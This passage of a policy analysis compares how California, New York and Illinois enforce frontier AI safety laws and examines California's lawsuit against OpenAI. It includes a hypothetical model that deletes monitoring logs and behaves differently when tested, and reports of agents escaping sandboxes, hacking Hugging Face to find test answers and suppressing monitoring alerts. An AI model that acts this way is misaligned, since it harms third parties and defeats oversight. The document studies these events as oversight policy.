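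Two less obvious cuts affect what an enforcer can find out. The July version of the bill treated any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a reportable incident, but the final law counts it only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and hadn't yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, and California would learn of it, if at all, too late to prevent harm.

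The July bill also required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use. Under the final law, they instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Confidentiality helps protect the assessments from thieves and competitors, but it also prevents academics and journalists from checking them, which leaves more of the checking to the state.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised yearly summary. It can also designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. Whistleblowers' reports go to the Attorney General, so companies' and employees' accounts of an incident reach different offices. Either office may pass incident reports on, but the committee's summary lists no duty to do so.

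### New York's office

New York's legislature first planned to rely on the attorney general. Under the original RAISE Act, developers would have published a redacted version of their safety protocols, and the attorney general could have read the full one. Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and signed it after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says developers' reports now go not to the attorney general but to an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and insurers.

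The amended Act defines this office only as one that reports to the head of DFS and implements the law. It sets no staffing level and requires no technical expertise, and the law firm Davis Polk describes the office as "as-yet-unnamed". The office could become an expert division, like the Frontier Model Division that SB 1047 would have created, or just a few financial regulators given an extra duty.

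DFS charges large frontier developers a proportional share of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. The section on these charges sets no ceiling on the total, so in principle the department could hire as many engineers as it needed and pass on their salaries. It would still have to persuade them to work for a state government when AI companies can pay more.

Large developers also have to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the costs. This requirement had not taken effect by early October 2026. The Act doesn't make registration depend on a judgement that the company's models are safe, although the requirement resembles a licence. The information the Act lists is administrative: the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and three people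 the state can contact. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

The power to make rules is the office's most important advantage over its counterparts in the other two states. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference article, says the office can adopt rules to implement the Act as needed. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its authority "broad", and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), another legal alert, counts it among the main features of the final law. The Act itself sets the 72-hour deadline, the computing threshold and the maximum penalties, so changing them would presumably take another act. But the office could specify what a framework has to contain to count as describing something "in detail", and could revise that list as testing methods improve.

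The office shares enforcement with the attorney general. If a developer fails to register, gives false information in its statement or doesn't pay its share, the office can act after notice and a hearing. The attorney general sues over more serious breaches, such as failing to report an incident, making misleading statements about risk or departing from the company's own framework. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the codified section on reporting, the office "shall consider" passing incident reports to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it doesn't have to pass on any.

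### Illinois's audits

Illinois gave its attorney general more direct access to the evidence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency at the same time, and both must review the reports. The agency collects fees and yearly registration statements, and can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's larger penalties.

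The Act gives neither of them a general power to write rules. The agency designs the reporting forms and lists equivalent federal standards on its website. From 2029, it also recommends changes to the Act in a yearly report.

The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also see it as a significant step beyond the earlier laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification, since the state no longer relies only on documents that developers write about themselves.

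From 2028, when the duty to have a framework also begins, every large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It can protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking.

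The auditor then writes a report, which the lead auditor signs, on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the agency. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it.

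Even so, the attorney general may be able to get the full text. The developer has to keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the attorney general or the agency from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected that either office might obtain one. The attorney general would most likely do so by subpoena during an investigation. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General demand the full report directly.

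### A late and misleading report

A hypothetical case shows how these arrangements might work. On 1 May 2028, engineers at a large frontier developer discover that one of the company's internal models has been deleting entries from the logs staff use to monitor it. The deleted entries recorded the model's attempts to reach the servers that store its weights. Nobody has been hurt. The company decides that this is a critical safety incident because the model has deceived its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

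It reports the incident on 21 May and says that retraining has solved the problem, since the model deleted nothing in 500 later tests. It doesn't mention that the model could easily recognise those tests as tests. When engineers disguised 100 further tests as ordinary work, the model deleted log entries in 30 of them.

If the reporting period began on 1 May, the report is five days late in California and 17 days late in New York and Illinois. But a reader may not be able to tell. All three laws require the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. They don't require the form to cover the date the developer found out, which the deadline depends on. The agencies could ask for that date on their forms.

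The company could also dispute when the 72 hours began. In New York and Illinois, they run from when the company knew enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. It might argue that on 1 May it had found only some missing log entries, and that it needed another two and a half weeks to establish that they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Answering that argument takes someone who understands how quickly competent engineers would have reached the same conclusion, so even a breach that looks clerical can depend on technical evidence.

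The misleading claim about the tests is harder to catch, because somebody has to ask whether the model behaved differently when it didn't know it was being tested. An AI safety researcher would probably think of this at once, but an official who usually works on wildfires and earthquakes might not.

In California the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 doesn't require the office's reviewers to know anything about AI. The Attorney General might first hear about the disguised tests from an employee. SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. But legislators removed the protection for contractors when they narrowed the bill, so an outside tester who had run the disguised tests would take a larger risk by reporting them.

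The New York report goes to the DFS office. If the office has hired people with experience testing models, they could spot the gap, and they might have seen similar claims from other developers. If the office suspected the company of misleading it, it could pass the report to the attorney general. It could also write a rule requiring every company that claims to have fixed such a problem to disclose whether the model could recognise the tests. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so an employee in New York would have to rely on other laws.

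In Illinois the attorney general gets the report on 21 May and can start an investigation without waiting for another agency. The emergency management agency also reads the report, though the Act doesn't require either office to have AI expertise. As in California, employees can take their concerns to the attorney general. The auditor might not arrive for several months, and incident reports aren't directly part of its job, because the audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and public statements, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section.

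A conscientious auditor could still examine the incident as a test of two duties. The company must follow its framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the section covered by the audit also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A cautious auditor could leave the incident alone, however, and still meet the Act's literal requirements.

If California or Illinois wanted companies to disclose how they had tested a fix, an agency could perhaps add a question to its form, but only the legislature could make a binding rule. The California Department of Technology's yearly review wouldn't help, because it covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers.

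California's Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million for the late report and another $1 million for the misleading statement. In New York and Illinois, the total might be $4 million each if a court treated the late report as a first violation and the misleading statement as a later one. The company would then owe at most $10 million across the three states. That is 2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than five hours. If an honest report would have delayed a major product by a week, the penalties alone would give a company that size little reason to write one.

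The attorney general might not win even this much. All three laws excuse a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The company would point to its 500 clean tests. The state's lawyers could answer part of that defence with internal emails showing that managers knew about the disguised tests, but they would need an expert to explain to the judge why the 100 disguised tests mattered more than the other 500.

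### Where the expertise would come from

New York's office seems more likely than Illinois's auditors to catch the error promptly, if the office hires the right people. It would read reports all year from every frontier developer the Act covers. A yearly audit examines one company and might begin long after that company released the retrained model.

The office's weakness is that it relies mainly on what developers send it. An incident report can be a few sentences long, and the quarterly documents are summaries. New York's reporting section gives the office no power to inspect a developer or run its own tests. The office could ask questions of the contact named in the company's registration, but the Act makes that person responsible for "receiving" inquiries and doesn't expressly require an answer. An expert at DFS might suspect that the 500 tests were worthless but be unable to prove it.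 The office could narrow this gap with rules that require fuller reports.

An auditor would be entitled to the materials it needed to check the company's compliance, and could plausibly ask for the results of the disguised tests. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can hire a different one the next year. Illinois bans the most blatant conflicts of interest but not this one. The Act also does not create a body to accredit auditors. It requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but such standards for the safety of frontier models are still at an early stage. In 2025 the California committee thought auditors would need until 2030 to prepare, whereas Illinois has given them until 2028.

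An Illinois audit also measures a company against its own framework. If the framework commits the company only to retesting a model after an incident, 500 easily recognised tests may be enough to comply. Anthropic has proposed a more demanding review, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes in its SB 813 analysis. Independent evaluators would have access to a developer's most capable models and would publish their own view of the risks, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. In the invented case, an evaluator with access to the model could have run disguised tests itself.

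The audit probably helps a prosecutor most by showing what to ask for. If an audit report mentioned a departure from the company's incident procedures, even with the details redacted, the Illinois attorney general would have a reason to investigate and a specific document to subpoena. The lead auditor, whose signature certifies the results, might also be a valuable witness. New York's attorney general would have no such report and would depend on the DFS office to pass on what it had noticed.

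Both states could improve these arrangements without creating a new agency. New York could require its office to send every incident report to the attorney general with a technical assessment. That would restore something like the advisory duty that Wiener gave the Frontier Model Division and later dropped. Illinois could extend the audit to incident reports and give the attorney general the unredacted version. Neither change would put an engineer on the attorney general's staff, but the attorney general would learn what engineers elsewhere had seen.

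## The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company tested dangerous AI models without proper safeguards and misled the public about how carefully it did so, and that hundreds of its agents then broke into another company's systems. He is relying on general laws that California had long before its law on frontier models, so the suit is a good test of what a general prosecutor can do without a specialist statute or agency.

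### From the intrusion to the lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks, because the filters would have hidden the models' full ability. The models ran in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to do either. They apparently did this because they had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

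The known damage was small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which seemed to be linked to hacking tests. However, Hugging Face had to detect and stop the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
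| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out about 17,600 recorded actions, including roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its evidence |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a detailed account, and outside researchers publish their own |
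| September | Bonta announces a formal investigation |
| 20 September | Another OpenAI agent escapes its sandbox during a training run |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits bring a complaint against OpenAI and four other AI companies |
| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI |

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the group of 15, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Sources differ on when Bonta first demanded documents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates his subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Both may be right, because Bonta's complaint mentions "subpoenas" in the plural.

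### What Bonta alleges

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business whose board the Foundation appoints. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaint contains two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

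The first claim is partly about honesty and, according to IBTimes UK, also covers the unauthorised access itself. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's systems. He also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

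For the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that careless testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. His announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), objects that the public would have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The July intrusion did little known damage, so this claim depends heavily on what might happen next time. To support it, the state describes other alleged incidents involving a software library, the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and OpenAI's own research systems.

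The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. Bonta's press release calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", but Rijo points out that the complaint counts losses of control, only some of which it describes as attacks on outsiders. For example, an agent that escapes to the internet but does nothing harmful there is out of control without having attacked anyone.

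Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the alleged nuisance. He also seeks repayment of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim.

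### Why SB 53 is not one of the claims

Bonta brought neither claim under SB 53. A plaintiff can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still support that claim, but accounts of the complaint describe it as based on misleading statements and unauthorised access.

The most likely reason is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, counting a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Under that definition, OpenAI could have lost control of its agents 80 times without ever having to report it.

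Deception can be reportable even if it injures no one, but KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Bonta could perhaps have argued that any deception during the test was reportable. He would still have had to show that it materially raised catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do with an intrusion that reached five datasets.

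Bonta's allegations are closer to SB 53's ban on departing from a published framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but that ban allows a good-faith defence. The law has also applied only since January 2026, while the complaint refers to safety assurances OpenAI gave over several years. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive people, whether or not it concerned catastrophic risk.

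The older Unfair Competition Law has much smaller penalties than SB 53. Its maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, or less than 11 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

The court might instead count each person who received a misleading message, as California courts have done in some deception cases. If 100,000 people had received one from each defendant, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The size of the penalty therefore depends much more on how the judge counts violations than on how many times OpenAI lost control of its agents.

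### Who found the evidence

Hugging Face and OpenAI supplied most of the technical findings. Hugging Face discovered the attack, and its investigators reconstructed the agents' actions. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers and later explained that the main one was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. It also admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

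METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's August account. The paper found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and the complaint also puts the number at about 700. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how it was scored. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If OpenAI disputes this, the judge may need an expert to explain what the agents were trying to do and whether their developer should have expected it.

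The investigation led OpenAI to admit to more than 80 losses of control. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. Bonta says he received little else. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

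Even so, he learned more than a private plaintiff could have. Four days before he sued, four nonprofits brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) supports its opening examples with news reports, including one about an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Platkin no longer has an attorney general's subpoena power, so his clients had to begin with what journalists and companies had published.

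If Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion, Bonta would probably have had nothing to investigate. OpenAI says that it, too, learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. A dedicated regulator might not have known sooner. One that depended on the incident reports SB 53 requires would have received none, because nobody was hurt. It would have needed the power to inspect test environments or a rule requiring developers to report every escape. Legislators could have developers send those reports to an attorney general without creating an agency.

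Technical staff would have helped more once the facts were public. The press release's figure of 80 cyber incidents was one mistake. Another was in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which described OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI was only testing the model internally. The difference matters because most safety checks focus on the moment of release, and this attack came before it. Press releases are written less carefully than court documents, so these mistakes are weak evidence of how well the state's lawyers will argue the case.

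### What a judge could order

The suit could force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has already promised both. In August it described more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. OpenAI could drop these voluntary measures if they slowed research, but if a court ordered them, it would risk punishment for contempt by doing so.

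The escape on 20 September suggests an order could still be useful. According to the complaint, an agent got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, even though OpenAI had by then strengthened its security. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. A judge could require OpenAI to stop such runs automatically when an agent escapes.

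A more general order would be harder to write. "Use a secure sandbox" is too vague to enforce, and a detailed list of controls might be out of date within a year. The judge would in effect be writing safety rules for one company, with advice from each side's hired experts. When Bonta was pressing OpenAI in 2025 to make ChatGPT safer for children, he left the methods to the company. "We leave it to them for the how," he said, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety* (2025). In a case about how a company tests its models, he can't do that without giving up much of what he is asking for.

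In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. But testing whether a model can hack is itself a safety precaution, and the results are misleading if the filters are on. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the public is better off if developers run such tests. The state's best answer is that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a better-isolated environment. To decide, the judge would have to know what better isolation would have cost and whether it would have worked.

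The claim about misleading statements requires less of this expertise. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and its agents spent days attacking another company without OpenAI noticing, the state can compare the promise with the records. Bonta could win on this claim without the judge deciding how secure a sandbox should be. But developers might respond to such a win by promising less, without making their tests any safer.

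Any order would also bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS, which supports Pusateri's claim that the problem is common to the industry. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He would need a separate case or settlement for each company, while a regulator with rulemaking power could impose the same testing rules on all of them at once.

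### The prosecutor's strengths

The best argument for general prosecutors is that the laws they enforce already cover conduct nobody foresaw. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, but Bonta could still sue, and he did so 18 weeks after the intrusion ended, without waiting for legislators to return. An agency limited to enforcing SB 53 might have had to tell the public that no reportable incident had occurred.

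His jurisdiction also covers several aspects of one company's conduct. "All antitrust laws apply, all consumer protection laws apply, all criminal laws apply," he told The San Francisco Standard in 2025. Other general prosecutors have used their own states' laws. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to children and others. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing over harm from the chatbot, according to the Associated Press. In Canada, British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a user who later carried out a school shooting, according to Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

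General laws may also survive political opposition that would eliminate a specialist statute. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal in Congress to override state laws on AI risks (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*). Depending on its wording, a federal ban on state AI rules might override SB 53 but leave in force the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every business.

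An attorney general can also have leverage over an AI company through laws unrelated to AI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and under California law a charity's assets must serve its charitable purpose. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* points out that the Attorney General has the authority and the duty to make sure they do. So when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed to satisfy both Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated. Either could have delayed the plan and perhaps stopped it.

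This gave the two attorneys general unusual access. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) quotes Bonta as saying that OpenAI "put some of their top people in a room with us". The attorneys general spent months reviewing the plan, aiming to secure "rigorous and robust oversight" of OpenAI's safety mission, according to Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

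They let it go ahead on 28 October 2025, on several conditions:

- the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business;
- those directors had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit could require precautions and halt the release of a model;
- OpenAI had to give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

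Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter relaying Politico's reporting, says California's agreement with OpenAI was binding. No California statute gave a regulator the power to impose such terms on OpenAI. The attorneys general could even negotiate over who inside the company had authority to stop a release.

The agreement had been in force for less than nine months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The committee's power to halt a release was of little direct use because the attack began during internal testing. A specialist might have asked for conditions on test environments as well, though few people worried about them in 2025. The complaint refers to the Foundation's duty to oversee safety, but neither of its two claims is for breach of the agreement. Bonta had more leverage before he approved the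 restructuring than he has had since.

A lawsuit restores some of that leverage through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. Bonta's lawyers can require OpenAI to produce internal documents and can question its engineers and executives under oath. They can ask when staff first noticed agents leaving the sandbox, who decided to continue and what happened in each of the other incidents. If OpenAI refuses without a good reason, the judge can punish it. Courts can enforce investigative subpoenas too, but in a lawsuit the judge already has the case and can also decide what OpenAI must pay or change.

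Discovery might well give the state a better account of those incidents than New York's new office could get under the RAISE Act, which gives it no express power to question engineers under oath. But discovery would come after the incidents, and a judge could keep sensitive documents confidential, in which case other developers might learn little from the incidents.

Bonta can also hire outside specialists to interpret the evidence. A few who know about sandboxes may be enough for one case, whereas a permanent agency would have to recruit for every kind of problem it might meet. According to The Criterion AI, an anonymous blog and so a weak source, Bonta has described his office as "beefing up" its AI expertise. Outside specialists can help him prove what went wrong, but unless he keeps them on, nobody in his office will be watching for the next escape.

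### Delay, settlements and elections

Bonta filed the suit quickly, but it may take years to resolve. His cases against Meta and TikTok over the alleged addictiveness of their platforms were both still going in November 2025, two years after he sued Meta. OpenAI could replace the models in the complaint several times before a trial. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but he would have to persuade the judge before the state had gathered most of its evidence. The same week Bonta sued OpenAI, Newsom released recommendations that would let state officials order an emergency shutdown themselves, according to CalMatters.

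The parties could settle much sooner. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning its product hardly ever invented something dangerous. Paxton's office investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate. It used the state's ordinary law against deceptive trade practices.

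Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it calculated any accuracy figure it advertised and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The settlement was sensible because hospitals could then judge the figures for themselves, and it took far less time than a trial. It also shows that a general prosecutor can challenge a technical claim about AI. But no court decided whether the advertising was illegal, the settlement bound only Pieces, and Paxton did not have to say how accurate such a product should be.

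A settlement with OpenAI could have the same advantages and limits. OpenAI might accept outside inspections of its test environments, which is more than SB 53 requires. In return, Bonta would probably have to drop the nuisance claim before a court ruled on it. Anthropic, Google and Meta would still not know whether careless testing is a public nuisance in California, and the next attorney general to bring such a claim would have to argue it from the beginning.

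A change of political leadership can undo even a finished case. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law across most industries, brought a complaint against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant. One of Rytr's tools produced customer reviews from very little information, and the FTC alleged that the reviews could contain invented details and deceive shoppers. Rytr agreed to stop selling the tool, and the FTC made its order final that December. Two of the five commissioners, both Republicans, had voted against the case, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. In December 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for a review of such orders, the FTC set the order aside, concluding that the complaint hadn't shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation.

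The dissenters had a serious argument, because people could also use the tool to draft honest reviews. But the facts about Rytr had hardly changed in a year, and the main difference was who ran the FTC. The FTC is an agency with rulemaking power and permanent staff, and its new leaders still reversed the order. A dedicated AI regulator with politically appointed leaders could do the same, so this weakness isn't limited to prosecutors.

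Bonta's successor could drop the OpenAI suit or settle it cheaply. The number of attorneys general offers some protection, since the 15 who wrote to OpenAI in August came from both parties and don't all face the voters in the same year. They warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026), so another state could bring its own case if California stopped pursuing OpenAI. That state couldn't enforce California's agreement with OpenAI, however, and would have to rely on its own laws.

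On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Unlike Bonta's suit, the inquiry could reach several laboratories at once. But the Commission's leaders will decide whether it leads to a case, and later leaders could reverse the result, as Ferguson's Commission did with Rytr.

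## Two proposals for a California AI commission in 2026

Two proposals in 2026 would have given California a public commission on AI safety. Ballot initiative 25-0034, which had a parallel measure, 25-0033, would have created an independent California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have put a commission inside an existing state agency. The initiative did not reach the ballot, and McNerney removed the commission from his bill about two weeks before Newsom signed it.

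An initiative would have let voters create a commission without the Legislature. It would also have been hard to change, because California legislators can't amend or repeal a statute that voters have passed unless the voters agree or the measure allows it. That would have protected the commission from the kind of late amendment that removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047. But it could also have made mistakes harder to correct. For example, updating an outdated computing threshold in the measure might have required another statewide vote.

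SB 813 went through the ordinary legislative process, starting in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. McNerney replaced that text with an AI bill in March and then rewrote it several times. Every AI version relied on private bodies to judge AI systems, and developers could choose whether to use those bodies. The versions differed mainly in who would supervise them.

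| | May 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | Attorney General | Eight-member commission in the Government Operations Agency | Seven-member commission in the Business and Consumer Services Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Who chooses the safety tests | Private bodies, in plans the Attorney General approves | Private bodies, in plans the commission approves | Commission, through published standards | Private bodies, in applications the agency judges |
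| Express power to write regulations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fees on the private bodies | Allowed | Allowed | None | None |
| Effect in a lawsuit over harm | Court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care | None stated | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | Same as July |

### Private regulators under the Attorney General

Under the 2025 bill, the private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs), would have certified that AI models and applications met good safety practice. Each applicant would have sent the Attorney General a plan for auditing developers and reducing dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. The Attorney General would have had to approve at least one MRO, with each approval lasting three years, but could not have changed an MRO's plan.

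To attract developers, the first version made certification an affirmative defence against claims that a certified model had injured someone or damaged property. Such a defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves everything else. The protection excluded only intentional misconduct.

The Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity" in its analysis for a hearing on 29 April 2025. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. The committee also worried that MROs would compete for clients by lowering their standards, since the worst penalty an MRO faced was losing its designation.

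Shavell's model supports the committee. In the invented example from the first section, a developer that is certain to be sued and can pay in full saves $250 million in expected liability by taking a $150 million precaution. With a complete defence, the developer would save nothing in liability, so it would take the precaution only if its MRO insisted.

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. Even this presumption could have changed the developer's decision. If it defeated half the suits that would otherwise succeed, the precaution would save the developer only $125 million, less than it cost.

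The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of trial lawyers, argued that no special protection was needed because courts can already consider whether a defendant followed a good safety standard. This seems right, since a developer with a certificate from a rigorous MRO could have shown it to the court under existing law. The extra protection would therefore have helped most where the MRO was lax.

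The bill would also have given the Attorney General, a general prosecutor, the unusual job of deciding whether an applicant's testing methods were viable and rigorous. One critic quoted in the Judiciary Committee's analysis said the office approving MROs should have technical expertise, and that the Attorney General's office wasn't the right one. The committee was unsure whether the Attorney General could keep monitoring the private regulators. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May 2025, and it didn't move again that year.

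### The January commission

In January 2026 McNerney gave the Attorney General's job to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. He placed it in the Government Operations Agency, where SB 1047 would have put its own board. He also dropped the legal protection for developers and renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

The Governor would have chosen six of the eight members. The other two seats would have gone to the Attorney General and the Director of Emergency Services, or people they designated, so the two main offices that receive reports under SB 53 would have been represented. Every member would have needed qualifications in AI technology or policy. None could work for a company that developed or deployed AI, or own shares in an AI company except through a fund. After leaving, members would have had to wait a year before taking a job with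 an IVO.

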